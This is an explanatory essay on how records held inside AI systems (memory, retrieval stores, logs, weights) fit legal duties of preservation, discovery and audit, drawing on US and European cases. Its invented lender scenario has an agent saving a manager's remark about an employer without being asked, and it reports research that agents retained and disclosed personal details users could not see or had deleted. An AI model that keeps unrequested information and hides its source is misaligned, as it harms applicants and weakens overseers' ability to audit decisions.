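# Information held inside AI systems and the duties to keep, produce and audit records

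## Where does an AI system keep what it knows, and which legal duties could miss it?

Companies and public bodies have long kept what they know in documents, and much of the law that lets outsiders check on them rests on that assumption. Parties to a lawsuit can demand each other's documents, inspectors can ask a bank for its files, and auditors trace figures in the accounts back to the papers behind them. Organisations now also give work to AI systems that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Many of these systems are AI agents, which take many steps, such as sending messages or assessing applications, with little human direction. An agent picks up information as it works, and some of it may never appear in a document that a person wrote.

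Whether the legal duties still reach it depends a good deal on where it sits.

### The places where information can sit

A language model answers by reading its current input, or "context window", which holds the instructions, the conversation so far and anything the surrounding software has added. This text is in ordinary language, and the software can copy or search it while it is there. It disappears when the session ends, and the oldest parts of a long session may drop out sooner, so anyone who wants to see it later needs a copy from somewhere else. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, point out that text in the window carries no label of its source unless someone adds one, and that dropping text leaves no trace that anything was erased.

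An agent's memory consists of notes it writes in one session and reads back in later ones. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes one of the simplest designs. The notes are text files in a folder called a store, which holds up to 2,000 of them, and the customer can list, read, edit and export them. Every change creates a new version, so a reviewer can see who changed what and when. Anthropic always keeps the recent versions but may delete older ones after 30 days, so a customer that wants a longer history has to export it.

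Notes also change form over time. *Memory types*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a short-term layer of raw conversation and a long-term layer of extracted facts and summaries. A background process merges these extracts with what the system already holds. The raw conversation expires after 90 days unless the customer sets a different period, from 7 to 365 days, so an extract can remain after the conversation it came from is gone. Ding and colleagues warn that such summaries can silently drop attributions that a later audit would need.

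Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, stores its memories as contact entries in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Microsoft tells administrators that they can search, export and delete most of these items. It also says that their retention policies for chats do not apply to memories and that memory actions are not recorded in the audit log. In *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, a Microsoft employee posting as davidrobbins (2026) added in May that a legal hold does not preserve memories either. In August, Microsoft (2026) put retention and version history for Copilot memory on its product roadmap, with release due in September.

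Users may see only part of what an agent has retained. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) ran about 3,800 sessions with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, posing as invented people with personal details unusual enough that the agents could not have learned them elsewhere. The memory visible to users showed on average about 20% fewer of these details than the agents held, and all five agents still disclosed some details after deletion. The researchers worked from outside the companies, so they inferred what was held from the agents' answers rather than by counting stored entries.

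A retrieval store is a searchable collection of passages, such as manuals or past cases, from which a system fetches text before answering. Many stores index each passage by an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that a question about late payers can find a passage about arrears. People can't interpret the numbers, but the store normally keeps the passage and its source alongside them, so staff can read and search the text. The collection changes when someone adds or removes a document. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, keeps its business customers' stores until the customers delete them, then removes them from its servers 30 days later. Ding and colleagues note that removing a document from the index does not undo its influence elsewhere. A summary may repeat it, and a model may have been trained on it.

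Weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine its answers. Training adjusts them and spreads what the model learns across so many of them that nobody can open the file and find a sentence stating a particular fact. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen data, which changes its weights or adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of giving models memory and found that support for auditing and deletion was weakest in the weights, while support for tracing sources and logging deletions was strongest in stores outside the model. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) likewise lists legal and compliance work among the uses for explicit stored memory and assigns general patterns to the weights.

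Weights stay the same until someone trains the model again, and a company can copy the file exactly and keep it indefinitely. The company can also remove a whole adapter, but it cannot delete a single fact the way it could delete a row from a table. What a model has learned shows only in its behaviour, and investigators would have to test it to find out how much they can recover.

AI systems also keep prompt and output logs, which are copies of what users or programs sent to a model and what it returned. The logs are usually plain text in an ordinary database that the company or its provider can search. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, advises that these logs often hold the most complete record of a user's dealings with an AI tool. How long the logs are kept depends on the contract. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved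 customers can arrange zero data retention, under which it does not store prompts and outputs after processing. This does not cover retrieval stores, uploaded files or fine-tuning jobs, which can remain until the customer deletes them. OpenAI also reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero data retention for particular customers while it investigates severe risks.

Some logs hold very little, such as Microsoft's audit log, which records that a Copilot exchange took place, when and with which user, but not the text, which is kept in the user's mailbox. An agent's settings are a poor substitute for that text. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but "only a run record shows what it did".

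### Four duties

People tend to speak of "record-keeping" as one obligation. For information inside an AI system it helps to pull four apart.

A duty to create requires someone to make a record. For instance, a US lender that turns down a consumer must generally send a notice of the decision. A duty to keep requires someone to retain material that already exists. It may last for a fixed period, as under the books-and-records rules for regulated firms, or it may begin when a company reasonably expects a lawsuit. The company then issues a litigation hold, which is an instruction to stop deleting relevant material. Losing evidence that it had a duty to preserve is called spoliation.

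A duty to produce requires someone to hand over material on demand. It arises mainly in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant information from the other. The US civil rules call digital material electronically stored information, or ESI, and the law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Prompts and Production* (2026) that courts treat prompts, outputs and usage logs as ESI like any other.

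A duty to submit to audit obliges an organisation to let an outsider test its claims against its records. This requires specific claims as well as records, because a claim such as "Our agent is safe" is too vague to test. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes that a claim about an agent is auditable only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the records support the claim.

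Regulation B is the federal rule against discrimination in lending. Under the text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender must keep an application, and any other "written or recorded information used in evaluating the application", for 25 months after it notifies the applicant of its decision (12 months for most business credit). Consumer Compliance Outlook lists notices of refusal among the papers a lender must keep. The 25-month rule covers what someone has written or recorded and does not require a credit officer to write down every thought. The trade magazine Banking Exchange adds that a lender may keep its records on a computer system if the system can regenerate the information in time for an examination, so the stored records must also be available for audit.

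The same item can satisfy one of these duties and escape another. In May 2026, a Copilot memory was easy to produce because an administrator's search would find it, but it was hard to keep because a hold did not stop the user from deleting it. The lender can preserve an entire fine-tuned model for 25 months and still have nothing to show an examiner who asks for the reason behind a refusal. The usual instruction to employees not to delete information may also fail to prevent a loss when the AI tool, not the employee, stores it, according to a law-firm note in the National Law Review.

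### An invented lender

Suppose a consumer lender uses an agent to assess loan applications, under US rules as they stood in late 2026. On 3 March, in the middle of another task, a manager mentions to the agent that staff of a certain employer are poor risks. The agent saves a note of this without being asked. This would not be unusual. Jarin and colleagues cite earlier research in which users had not initiated 96% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory.

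On 1 April a scheduled job merges the agent's notes into a summary. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents such a job, which reads the existing notes and up to 100 past transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces stale entries and writes the result to a new store, leaving the old one unmodified. The lender points its agent at the new store. The relevant line now reads "applicants from this employer: higher risk" and does not mention the manager. On 1 June the lender fine-tunes a model on transcripts of the agent's sessions, including the one from 3 March, and deploys it. On 10 June the system declines an applicant who works for the employer. The lender's written credit policy, which is in its retrieval store, does not mention the employer.

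| Copy | 3 March | 1 April | 1 June | 10 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current input of the 3 March session | Until the session ends | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Provider's 30-day log of that session | Exists | Exists for one more day | Gone | Gone |
| Lender's transcript of that session | Exists | Unless deleted | Exists (used for training) | Unless deleted |
| Original note | Exists | Exists | Unless deleted | Unless deleted |
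| Merged summary | – | Exists | Exists | Exists; the agent reads it |
| Fine-tuned weights | – | – | Exist, unreadable | Exist, unreadable |
| Log of the 10 June decision | – | – | – | Exists, perhaps for 30 days |

The cells marked "unless deleted" matter because deletion can be routine. Anthropic's guide to agent memory suggests that customers archive or delete the original store after switching to a merged one. That is sensible, but deleting a store also deletes its version history. If the lender deletes the original and clears its old transcripts once training is over, then by 10 June the manager's remark survives only as one unsigned line in a summary and some unknown change in the weights.

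Regulation B covers some of these leftovers more clearly than others. If the lender notifies the applicant on 10 June, it must keep the records the rule covers until 10 July two years later, while a provider's log of the decision could be gone by 10 July of the same year. The summary seems to count as recorded information used in evaluating the application, since the agent read it that day. The original note is a harder case, because it shaped the summary but nobody consulted it on 10 June. A tendency in the weights is harder still, because it may have affected the decision without anyone having "recorded" it in the usual sense. Determining which of these, if any, affected the decision is a separate, technical problem.

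The applicant now needs the answer more than before. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that, from 21 July 2026, the regulation no longer recognises the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results for a protected group, whatever the lender's motive. An applicant's employer is not a protected characteristic, but where most of a workforce shares a national origin, a rule about the employer can serve as a proxy for national origin. An applicant who suspects this will now need evidence of the lender's reasons.

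It is fairer to compare the agent's note with a human loan officer's memory than with a perfect filing system. If the manager had made the same remark to an officer over lunch, the officer would ordinarily have had no duty to write it down, and it might have influenced decisions for years without leaving a record. The agent's note is more useful to anyone checking on the lender because it has a date and exact wording. But a lawyer can put an officer, though not a model, under oath and ask who made the remark and whether it counted against the applicant, and an officer who lies risks prosecution. The applicant's lawyer could still question the manager, but by 10 June the summary no longer names the manager, so the lawyer may not know whom to ask unless the lender had to keep the earlier copies and hand them over.

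## Must information held in an AI system be handed over in a lawsuit?

Suppose the rejected applicant sues the lender in a US federal court, arguing that its treatment of one employer's staff was a proxy for discrimination by national origin. The applicant's lawyer asks for everything the lender's system holds about that employer. The lender will probably have to hand over the agent's notes, the contents of the retrieval store and any surviving logs, if they are relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the case. K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the early rulings, takes the same view of prompts, outputs and activity logs. It is much less certain whether the lender must hand over the fine-tuned weights. No court appears to have decided whether what a model has learned is stored information that a party must produce.

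### The wording of Rule 34

Rule 34 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* is the main tool for getting documents from an opponent. It lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample material that the other side holds. The definition in Rule 34(a)(1)(A) lists writings, drawings, photographs and similar items, and ends with "other data or data compilations". That phrase covers data regardless of who produced it or whether a person could read it. An AI agent's note is data just as a manager's would be, and a database such as a retrieval store is clearly a data compilation. A file of model weights is a long list of numbers, so it is also data, at least literally.

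The rule goes on to cover information "stored in any medium from which information can be obtained". The committee that drafts the rules added the term "electronically stored information" (ESI) in 2006. It wanted a definition broad enough for every current type of computer-based information and "flexible enough to encompass future changes and developments". A company therefore cannot resist a request merely because its technology is new. It can still argue that nobody can obtain information from the medium, which matters for model weights.

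A party may obtain the information directly or "after translation by the responding party into a reasonably usable form". The provision for translation dates from 1970, when companies kept computer data on media that nobody could read unaided. The committee explained then that a company might have to use its own equipment to make the data usable, often by supplying a print-out. The rule therefore still covers data held in an unreadable format.

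Rule 34 sets no minimum time for which a medium must hold information. In *Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell* (2007), Judge Cooper applied the rule to data held only briefly in a server's working memory, or RAM. Film studios had sued a website that allegedly helped users find pirated films, and they wanted data showing which files users had requested. The site kept no log of these requests, but each one passed through RAM and could stay there for up to six hours. Cooper rejected the site's argument that "stored" means stored for later retrieval, relying on dictionaries that define storing as putting data into a memory unit, on the 2006 committee note, and on an appeals court ruling that a program loaded into RAM is fixed enough to count as a copy under copyright law. Cooper wrote that Rule 34 requires "no greater degree of permanency" than is needed to obtain the data, and nobody disputed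 that the site could copy this data out of RAM.

In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, the site had objected that the studios were demanding records that would exist only if a court ordered the site to create them. EFF (2009), a digital-rights group, argued in a later brief that RAM data is transient, that virtually every digital device depends on it, and that the order broke the principle of treating electronic and paper discovery alike. Cooper had tried to limit this concern by keeping the ruling narrow. It bound only these defendants, and it followed findings that the data was important and that the studios had no reasonable alternative source. The order also allowed for masking users' internet addresses. Other trial courts do not have to follow the ruling.

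The text in an agent's context window is much like the data in *Bunnell*, and by Cooper's reasoning it is ESI for as long as the session lasts. A discovery request will rarely arrive before a particular session ends, but the *Bunnell* order required the site to start saving new data as it arrived. A court could make a similar order against a lender whose agent is still assessing applications.

### The lender's notes and passages

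The agent's memory is easy to produce because the notes are ordinary text that the lender can export as they are. A request would cover the merged summary, and also the original note and its version history if the lender still has them. The best-known disputes have concerned prompts and outputs, but the same rule applies to agents' notes. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What "AI Discovery" Means* (2025) lists AI-generated summaries among the material that opponents may seek when it relates to the dispute.

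A retrieval store holds both passages and embeddings, which are lists of numbers. If the lender handed over only the embeddings, the applicant could fairly object that they are not in a reasonably usable form. The lender could fix this by handing over the passages too. The applicant would then learn that the written credit policy does not mention the employer. To find out which passages the system fetched on 10 June, the applicant would also need a log of that decision.

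With the weights, getting anything out means running the model and putting questions to it, and it is debatable whether that is "translation".

### Relevance, burden and the OpenAI logs

Material that meets the definition in Rule 34 must also satisfy Rule 26(b)(1), which limits discovery to nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, courts consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. Courts have decided most disputes over AI material by applying these limits.

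The largest dispute comes from the copyright cases that the New York Times, other news publishers and authors have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. One of the plaintiffs' claims is that ChatGPT reproduces their work in its answers, so they asked for records of those answers. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversation logs, which an earlier order had stopped it from deleting, and the dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

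Magistrate Judge Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce the whole sample. OpenAI had by then spent about two and a half months removing identifying details from it. Wang found that OpenAI had not explained why this work, together with a protective order restricting the use of the material, would not protect its users. Wang also cited *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, in which a California judge had ordered production of a sample of 5 million records.

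OpenAI replied a week later that Anthropic had volunteered those records, so the California judge never had to rule on wholesale production. It added that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. In its formal objections, OpenAI said the plaintiffs had conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million sampled conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim of verbatim copying.

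The argument about relevance failed because conversations that contain none of the plaintiffs' text can still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Fair use is the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Wang refused to reconsider on 2 December. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein then upheld the orders as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the safeguards that Wang had thought sufficient: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order.

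Stein's ruling of 5 January 2026 has limited authority because a district judge reviewing a magistrate judge's discovery order decides only whether it was clearly wrong, not whether he or she would have made the same order. Another court could therefore allow a filtered production on similar facts without contradicting Stein.

In this case, though, the production grew when Wang ordered OpenAI on 9 March 2026 to produce 88 million more logs. These logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered and says that the parties were to discuss privacy protections at a confidential conference.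 The plaintiffs have also asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If they are right, the relevant material was always easier to find than they had been led to think. The court had still not ruled on the main copyright question in November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

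OpenAI was less successful when it and Microsoft requested every log from ChatExplorer, an internal tool through which New York Times staff use OpenAI's models. *Opinion & Order re NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (Wang, 2025) denied the request. Fair use concerns what the alleged copier did with the copyrighted work, so the way the newspaper's own employees used the resulting product had little relevance. The newspaper had already produced documents showing that its staff used these models, and the individual prompts would add nothing to that.

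Wang also found the request disproportionate. The newspaper said it would have to check more than 80,000 entries for legal privilege and the privilege that protects reporters' sources. At one minute each, that would take about 1,333 hours and cost roughly $1 million at $750 an hour. The court ordered production of the 20 million conversations but not the 80,000 entries, mainly because the conversations bore on a disputed issue. The lender in the invented case would struggle to make the newspaper's argument about relevance, because the applicant's whole claim concerns why the lender's system refused a loan. The lender might still narrow the request to the one employer, similar applications and the months around the decision.

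### Training data and the inside of a model

Some plaintiffs have asked for the data a model learned from, as well as logs of what it did. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sought the datasets that Meta had used to fine-tune its Llama models, and Meta denied that these contained their books. The judge, quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Request for AI Training Data* (2025), observed that the authors could not prove what was in the datasets because they did not have them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that they had shown enough to be "entitled to learn" whether their books were included. However, the judge refused to require the raw or original data because its size made production unduly burdensome, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

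This helps the loan applicant, because the lender fine-tuned its model on transcripts of the agent's sessions. Following *Kadrey*, the applicant should be able to get the relevant transcripts without first proving that the manager's remark is in them. The parallel is imperfect because in *Kadrey* copying books into a dataset was part of the alleged wrong, whereas the lender's transcripts would only be evidence of how a decision was made.

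Other rulings on how much training data must be handed over have differed, depending on how closely the data matched the claim. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the company offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more from a dataset used for its GPT-4 model, but in January 2025 the court ordered it to produce the complete set under a security protocol. Bloomberg Law's *Midjourney May Withhold Some Datasets Used to Train AI* (2025) reports a ruling that artists suing the image generator Midjourney could have only the datasets it had obtained from one organisation, because producing the rest would be disproportionate. Mealey's *AI Copyright Plaintiffs Blocked From Expanded Discovery For 3rd Time* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge in a case against the chipmaker Nvidia also limited discovery to one dataset, The Pile, which contains the works at issue.

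Developers regard this material as a trade secret, but courts have not refused requests on that ground alone. They usually control access instead. Debevoise notes that in the New York Times case, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection.

Courts expect a good reason before they order a company to disclose its most sensitive property to a competitor. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, which are suing Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, wanted OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have integrated their own chatbot. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) denied the request, finding the code irrelevant and its production disproportionate in any event. It added that a party seeking source code must first try to get the information it needs by other means. The Texas court placed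 the burden on OpenAI as the party resisting, while Wang had placed the initial burden on the party asking, so where someone sues may affect a close case. A model's weights are at least as valuable to a rival as source code, and a judge would probably treat them with the same caution.

The closest thing to an order about weights is a ruling of 15 June 2026 in *Disney v. Midjourney*. Midjourney, the defendant, had asked the studios about their own AI work. The court directed the studios to produce documents sufficient to show how they had developed or trained certain consumer tools, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights" (as quoted in Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). But "documents sufficient to show" may mean papers that describe the weights rather than the files themselves, and the court was deciding what was relevant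 to fair use. Tushnet's account doesn't suggest that anyone argued over whether weights are electronically stored information (ESI).

Under Rule 26(b)(2)(B), a party also need not search sources that it identifies as "not reasonably accessible" because of undue burden or cost. Old backup tapes are the standard example. If the other side objects, the party has to prove the burden or cost, and the court can still order production for good cause and attach conditions. Notes and passages that an administrator can search in minutes will not qualify. The lender can easily reach the file that holds a model's weights but may need specialists to extract any information from it, and it is unclear whether the exception covers that situation.

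### Privilege

Privilege protects some prompts and outputs completely. *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a July 2026 survey by the law firm Kilpatrick, finds that protection depends on who created the material and why. Lawyers' preparation for a lawsuit is "work product", and courts give the strongest protection to the parts that reveal the lawyers' thinking. In *Tremblay*, that strongest protection covered the prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT. But a spreadsheet of employees' prompts in the OpenAI litigation was not privileged because it contained no legal advice, even though in-house lawyers had supposedly asked for it.

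A party can also lose the protection by relying on the material. In *Concord*, music publishers sued Anthropic, then ran tests on its model and planned to have witnesses testify about them. The court held that the publishers had waived protection for the prompts used in those tests, but it left their prompts from before the suit protected.

Giving a prompt to an outside AI company does not necessarily waive work-product protection. Midjourney argued that the studios had waived it by typing prompts into a service whose terms make prompts public by default. The court disagreed because investigating before a lawsuit is a normal part of preparing one. Tushnet worries that the rulings make it harder for Midjourney to show how much effort it took to produce an infringing image.

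The manager's remark to the lending agent has no such protection, because it was business talk with no lawyer involved. But if the company's lawyers use the same agent with a shared memory, a scheduled merge might put their advice and the manager's remark into one summary. Someone would then have to separate them before production, perhaps without any label showing where each line came from.

### Material that a vendor holds

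Rule 34 covers only material in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and much of the lender's information may be stored on another company's servers. Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, explains that control can include material a party has the legal right or the practical ability to obtain. Federal courts differ on whether practical ability is enough. If the lender's contract lets it export its usage data, a court may well find that the lender controls that data and must produce it. The firm also thinks a business that only licenses an AI tool could be in a different position from OpenAI, which built and owns the system in dispute.

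The lender probably has control of the agent's notes, because the lender can list and export them. Its control of the provider's own 30-day log is less certain. If the lender has no right to a copy, the applicant would have to subpoena the provider, and the log could be deleted before the subpoena arrived.

A customer that fine-tunes a provider's closed model usually has only partial control over the resulting weights, because it can run them as often as it likes but cannot download them. The lender might therefore be unable to hand over the file but able to use the model to answer questions. If the provider were subpoenaed, it would object that the file includes its own model, unless it keeps the lender's changes in a separate adapter.

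### Are weights a record?

The argument that Rule 34 covers a model's weights starts with the rule's text. The weights are data stored on a disk or server, and anyone who runs the model and asks about the employer will get some information. Rule 34 has covered data that needs equipment to read for more than fifty years. A compressed archive is also unreadable until software expands it, and a company could not refuse to open one for that reason. On this view, asking the model questions is a way of translating the weights into readable form.

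The opposing argument is that a model composes its answer when asked, whereas an archive returns the same stored text to everyone who opens it. The model's answer can vary with the wording of the question and may be false, and nobody can check it against a sentence in the weights. Translation normally implies an original to compare the result with. Courts also generally hold that Rule 34 does not require a party to create documents, and an answer the model has never given looks like a new document. Weights would then resemble an employee's memory or skill, which an opponent can question the employee about under oath but cannot demand as a document. The *Bunnell* defendants lost a similar argument about creating records, but the data in their RAM had definite contents that they could copy, so the ruling offers little guidance on weights.

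Both arguments have force because they are partly about different questions. The file itself seems to be "data" that is "stored in any medium". The disagreement is over whether the holder must also run it, and whether the output was already stored in it. A Kansas court came close to the second question in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* reports that the court barred parties from putting discovery material into publicly accessible AI tools, partly because nobody can in practice claw back or delete data once a model has incorporated it. The court accepted that a model can retain data, but it was not deciding whether anyone can get that data out, which is what Rule 34 depends on.

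The loan applicant may not need a court to settle this. The file of weights alone would be of little use, and the power in Rule 34 to "test, or sample" suggests a more practical request, which is for an expert to put agreed questions to the model in a secure setting while the lender or its provider keeps the file. A judge who followed the Texas ruling would first ask whether the applicant had tried less sensitive sources, such as the training transcripts, the summary and the manager. If the transcripts still exist, they are better evidence, and the judge could reasonably decline to order the test. If the lender has deleted them, the applicant has a much stronger case for testing the model. Approval would still not be automatic, because the committee cautioned in 2006 that the power to test does not give parties a routine right of access to each other's systems.

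## In law, do a model's weights contain the information it learned?

No court has settled whether Rule 34 covers a model's weights, but judges and regulators in other areas of law have had to decide whether a model contains a song, a photograph or somebody's personal details. Their answers conflict, partly because one model could repeat the disputed material and another apparently could not. They also conflict because copyright and data protection statutes apply different tests to the same file.

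### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that licenses music on behalf of its creators, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports GEMA's claim that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot repeated large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions. OpenAI replied that its models do not store specific training texts and only reflect what they learned from the data as a whole.

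The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court found copying both in the model, through memorisation, and in the chatbot's answers to users. The finding about the model matters more for records, because in making it the court accepted that the weights hold the lyrics even when nobody is asking for them.

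Nobody could locate the lyrics by inspecting the weights, so the court inferred from the chatbot's output that they were there. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the lyrics were long and complex, and the chatbot's versions overlapped with them so much that the court ruled out coincidence. The way the model generates text provided further evidence. A language model builds an answer from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that tokens in the memorised passages often had probabilities close to 100%.

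The court then applied the ordinary German rule on reproduction, which covers any technical form, including compressed files and thumbnails. According to TechnoLlama, the court found it enough that someone with suitable tools could make the work perceptible again "with some probability". The variation in a model's answers therefore did not help OpenAI. Under Rule 34, that variation is one of the better arguments for treating an answer as a new document.

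OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copying needed to assemble a training dataset, but did not extend it to lyrics that remain in the finished model, because by then they serve no further analysis. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. The order against storage makes sense only if storing the weights also stores the lyrics.

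The guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, on the copyright blog IPKat, criticises the court for treating statistical patterns as fixed copies. It objects that the court accepted the possibility of reconstructing a work as enough, even with no physical copy inside the model. This objection would be stronger if GEMA had needed thousands of elaborate prompts to extract the lyrics. But GEMA used simple questions and the model predicted the tokens with near certainty, so it is hard to see what the weights lack that a compressed file has. The critics do have a point about the wording of the test, because "some probability" has no obvious lower limit and could cover a passage that a model produces once in a million attempts.

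Hogan Lovells lists the ruling as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026) described it as still under appeal at the end of July. By then GEMA had won most of a second case, against the music generator Suno, in the regional court that issued the first ruling. The case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The second ruling, which was also open to appeal, forbids Suno to copy certain works or train on them without permission.

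The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, is also unlikely to settle the matter soon. *Like Company v Google*, brought by a Hungarian publisher, is its first case on generative AI. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the court's adviser recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing supports the assumption that the publisher's articles trained Google's models. Szpunar still took the view that using protected works for training involves reproducing them, but he warned that some of his opinions on these hypothetical points were provisional. The court does not have to follow his advice.

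### Photographs in London

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court of England and Wales reached the opposite result about a different kind of model. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette that Getty dropped a key part of its case during the trial, admitting it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. This left a claim of secondary infringement. UK law restricts importing or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy", and a copy made abroad can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty argued that making the model's weights in the UK would have infringed copyright.

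The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could be one. But Smith held that an article must be a copy to count as an infringing copy, and that Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes Smith's central finding that exposing weights to infringing copies during training does not make the resulting model an infringing copy.

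Smith also found that Stable Diffusion had generated images bearing Getty's watermark, and held Stability liable for trade mark infringement in limited circumstances. This is in some tension with the finding on copyright, because a model that can draw a company's watermark has clearly kept something from its training images. The model probably learned the watermark but not the individual photographs because the same mark appeared on a great many of them, while any single photograph appeared rarely. If so, a model's weights can contain some items from the training data without containing all of them.

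Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. A win for Getty might not settle whether a model's weights contain the information it learned, because Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. On that argument, the weights could be unlawful because of how Stability made them, whatever is in them. Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that the weights only enter the UK with the downloadable version of the model, since users of the web version send their requests to servers abroad.

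The Munich and London rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The model in the Munich case reproduced lyrics almost word for word, while the model in the London case did not store or reproduce the works in dispute. We can't tell from the London judgment how the court would have ruled if Getty had shown Stable Diffusion reproducing a particular photograph on request.

US courts have not reached this point. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending American copyright suits over generative AI, most of them about training. Early plaintiffs argued that a model is an unlawful adaptation of everything it was trained on, and judges generally rejected that. Whether a model contains a copy of a particular work is a narrower question that no US court has yet confronted. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a practical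 approach and find a copy only where it is straightforward to extract the work. They think this is the likeliest outcome under current law but an unsatisfying one as policy. (Lemley has represented AI developers in some of these cases, though not since at least July 2026.)

If they are right, a US court would give different answers about different works in the same model. That seems sensible and is consistent with the watermark.

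### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to see, correct and erase information that organisations hold about them. If a model's weights contain personal data, those rights might apply to the weights.

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German regional regulator, argued that a model's weights do not contain personal data. Software cuts the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. No single token identifies anybody. The EU's Court of Justice has treated things like exam answers and vehicle numbers as personal data, but those point to a particular person, and the regulator argued that relationships between fragments of words do not. It also rejected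 a comparison with encryption, because the right key can completely restore an encrypted text but no key can restore a model's training data.

The argument about tokens is too broad, because it would also imply that an ordinary personnel file is not personal data. The file is made of letters or, on a disk, ones and zeros, none of which identifies anyone. It is personal data because someone can recover a statement about a person from the way those pieces are arranged. The encryption point is better, because a model cannot return everything it was trained on, but a model could lose nearly all of its training data and still retain one customer's address.

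The paper does address extraction, mostly with practical arguments. A plausible statement about a person may match the training data by chance. To rule that out, an attacker must compare the output with the original data, which developers rarely publish. The attack also takes expertise and might break German law. The Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and take proportionate effort. The paper mentions research in which the queries for an attack cost only $200, but says this figure excludes the researchers' skill and time and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of data.

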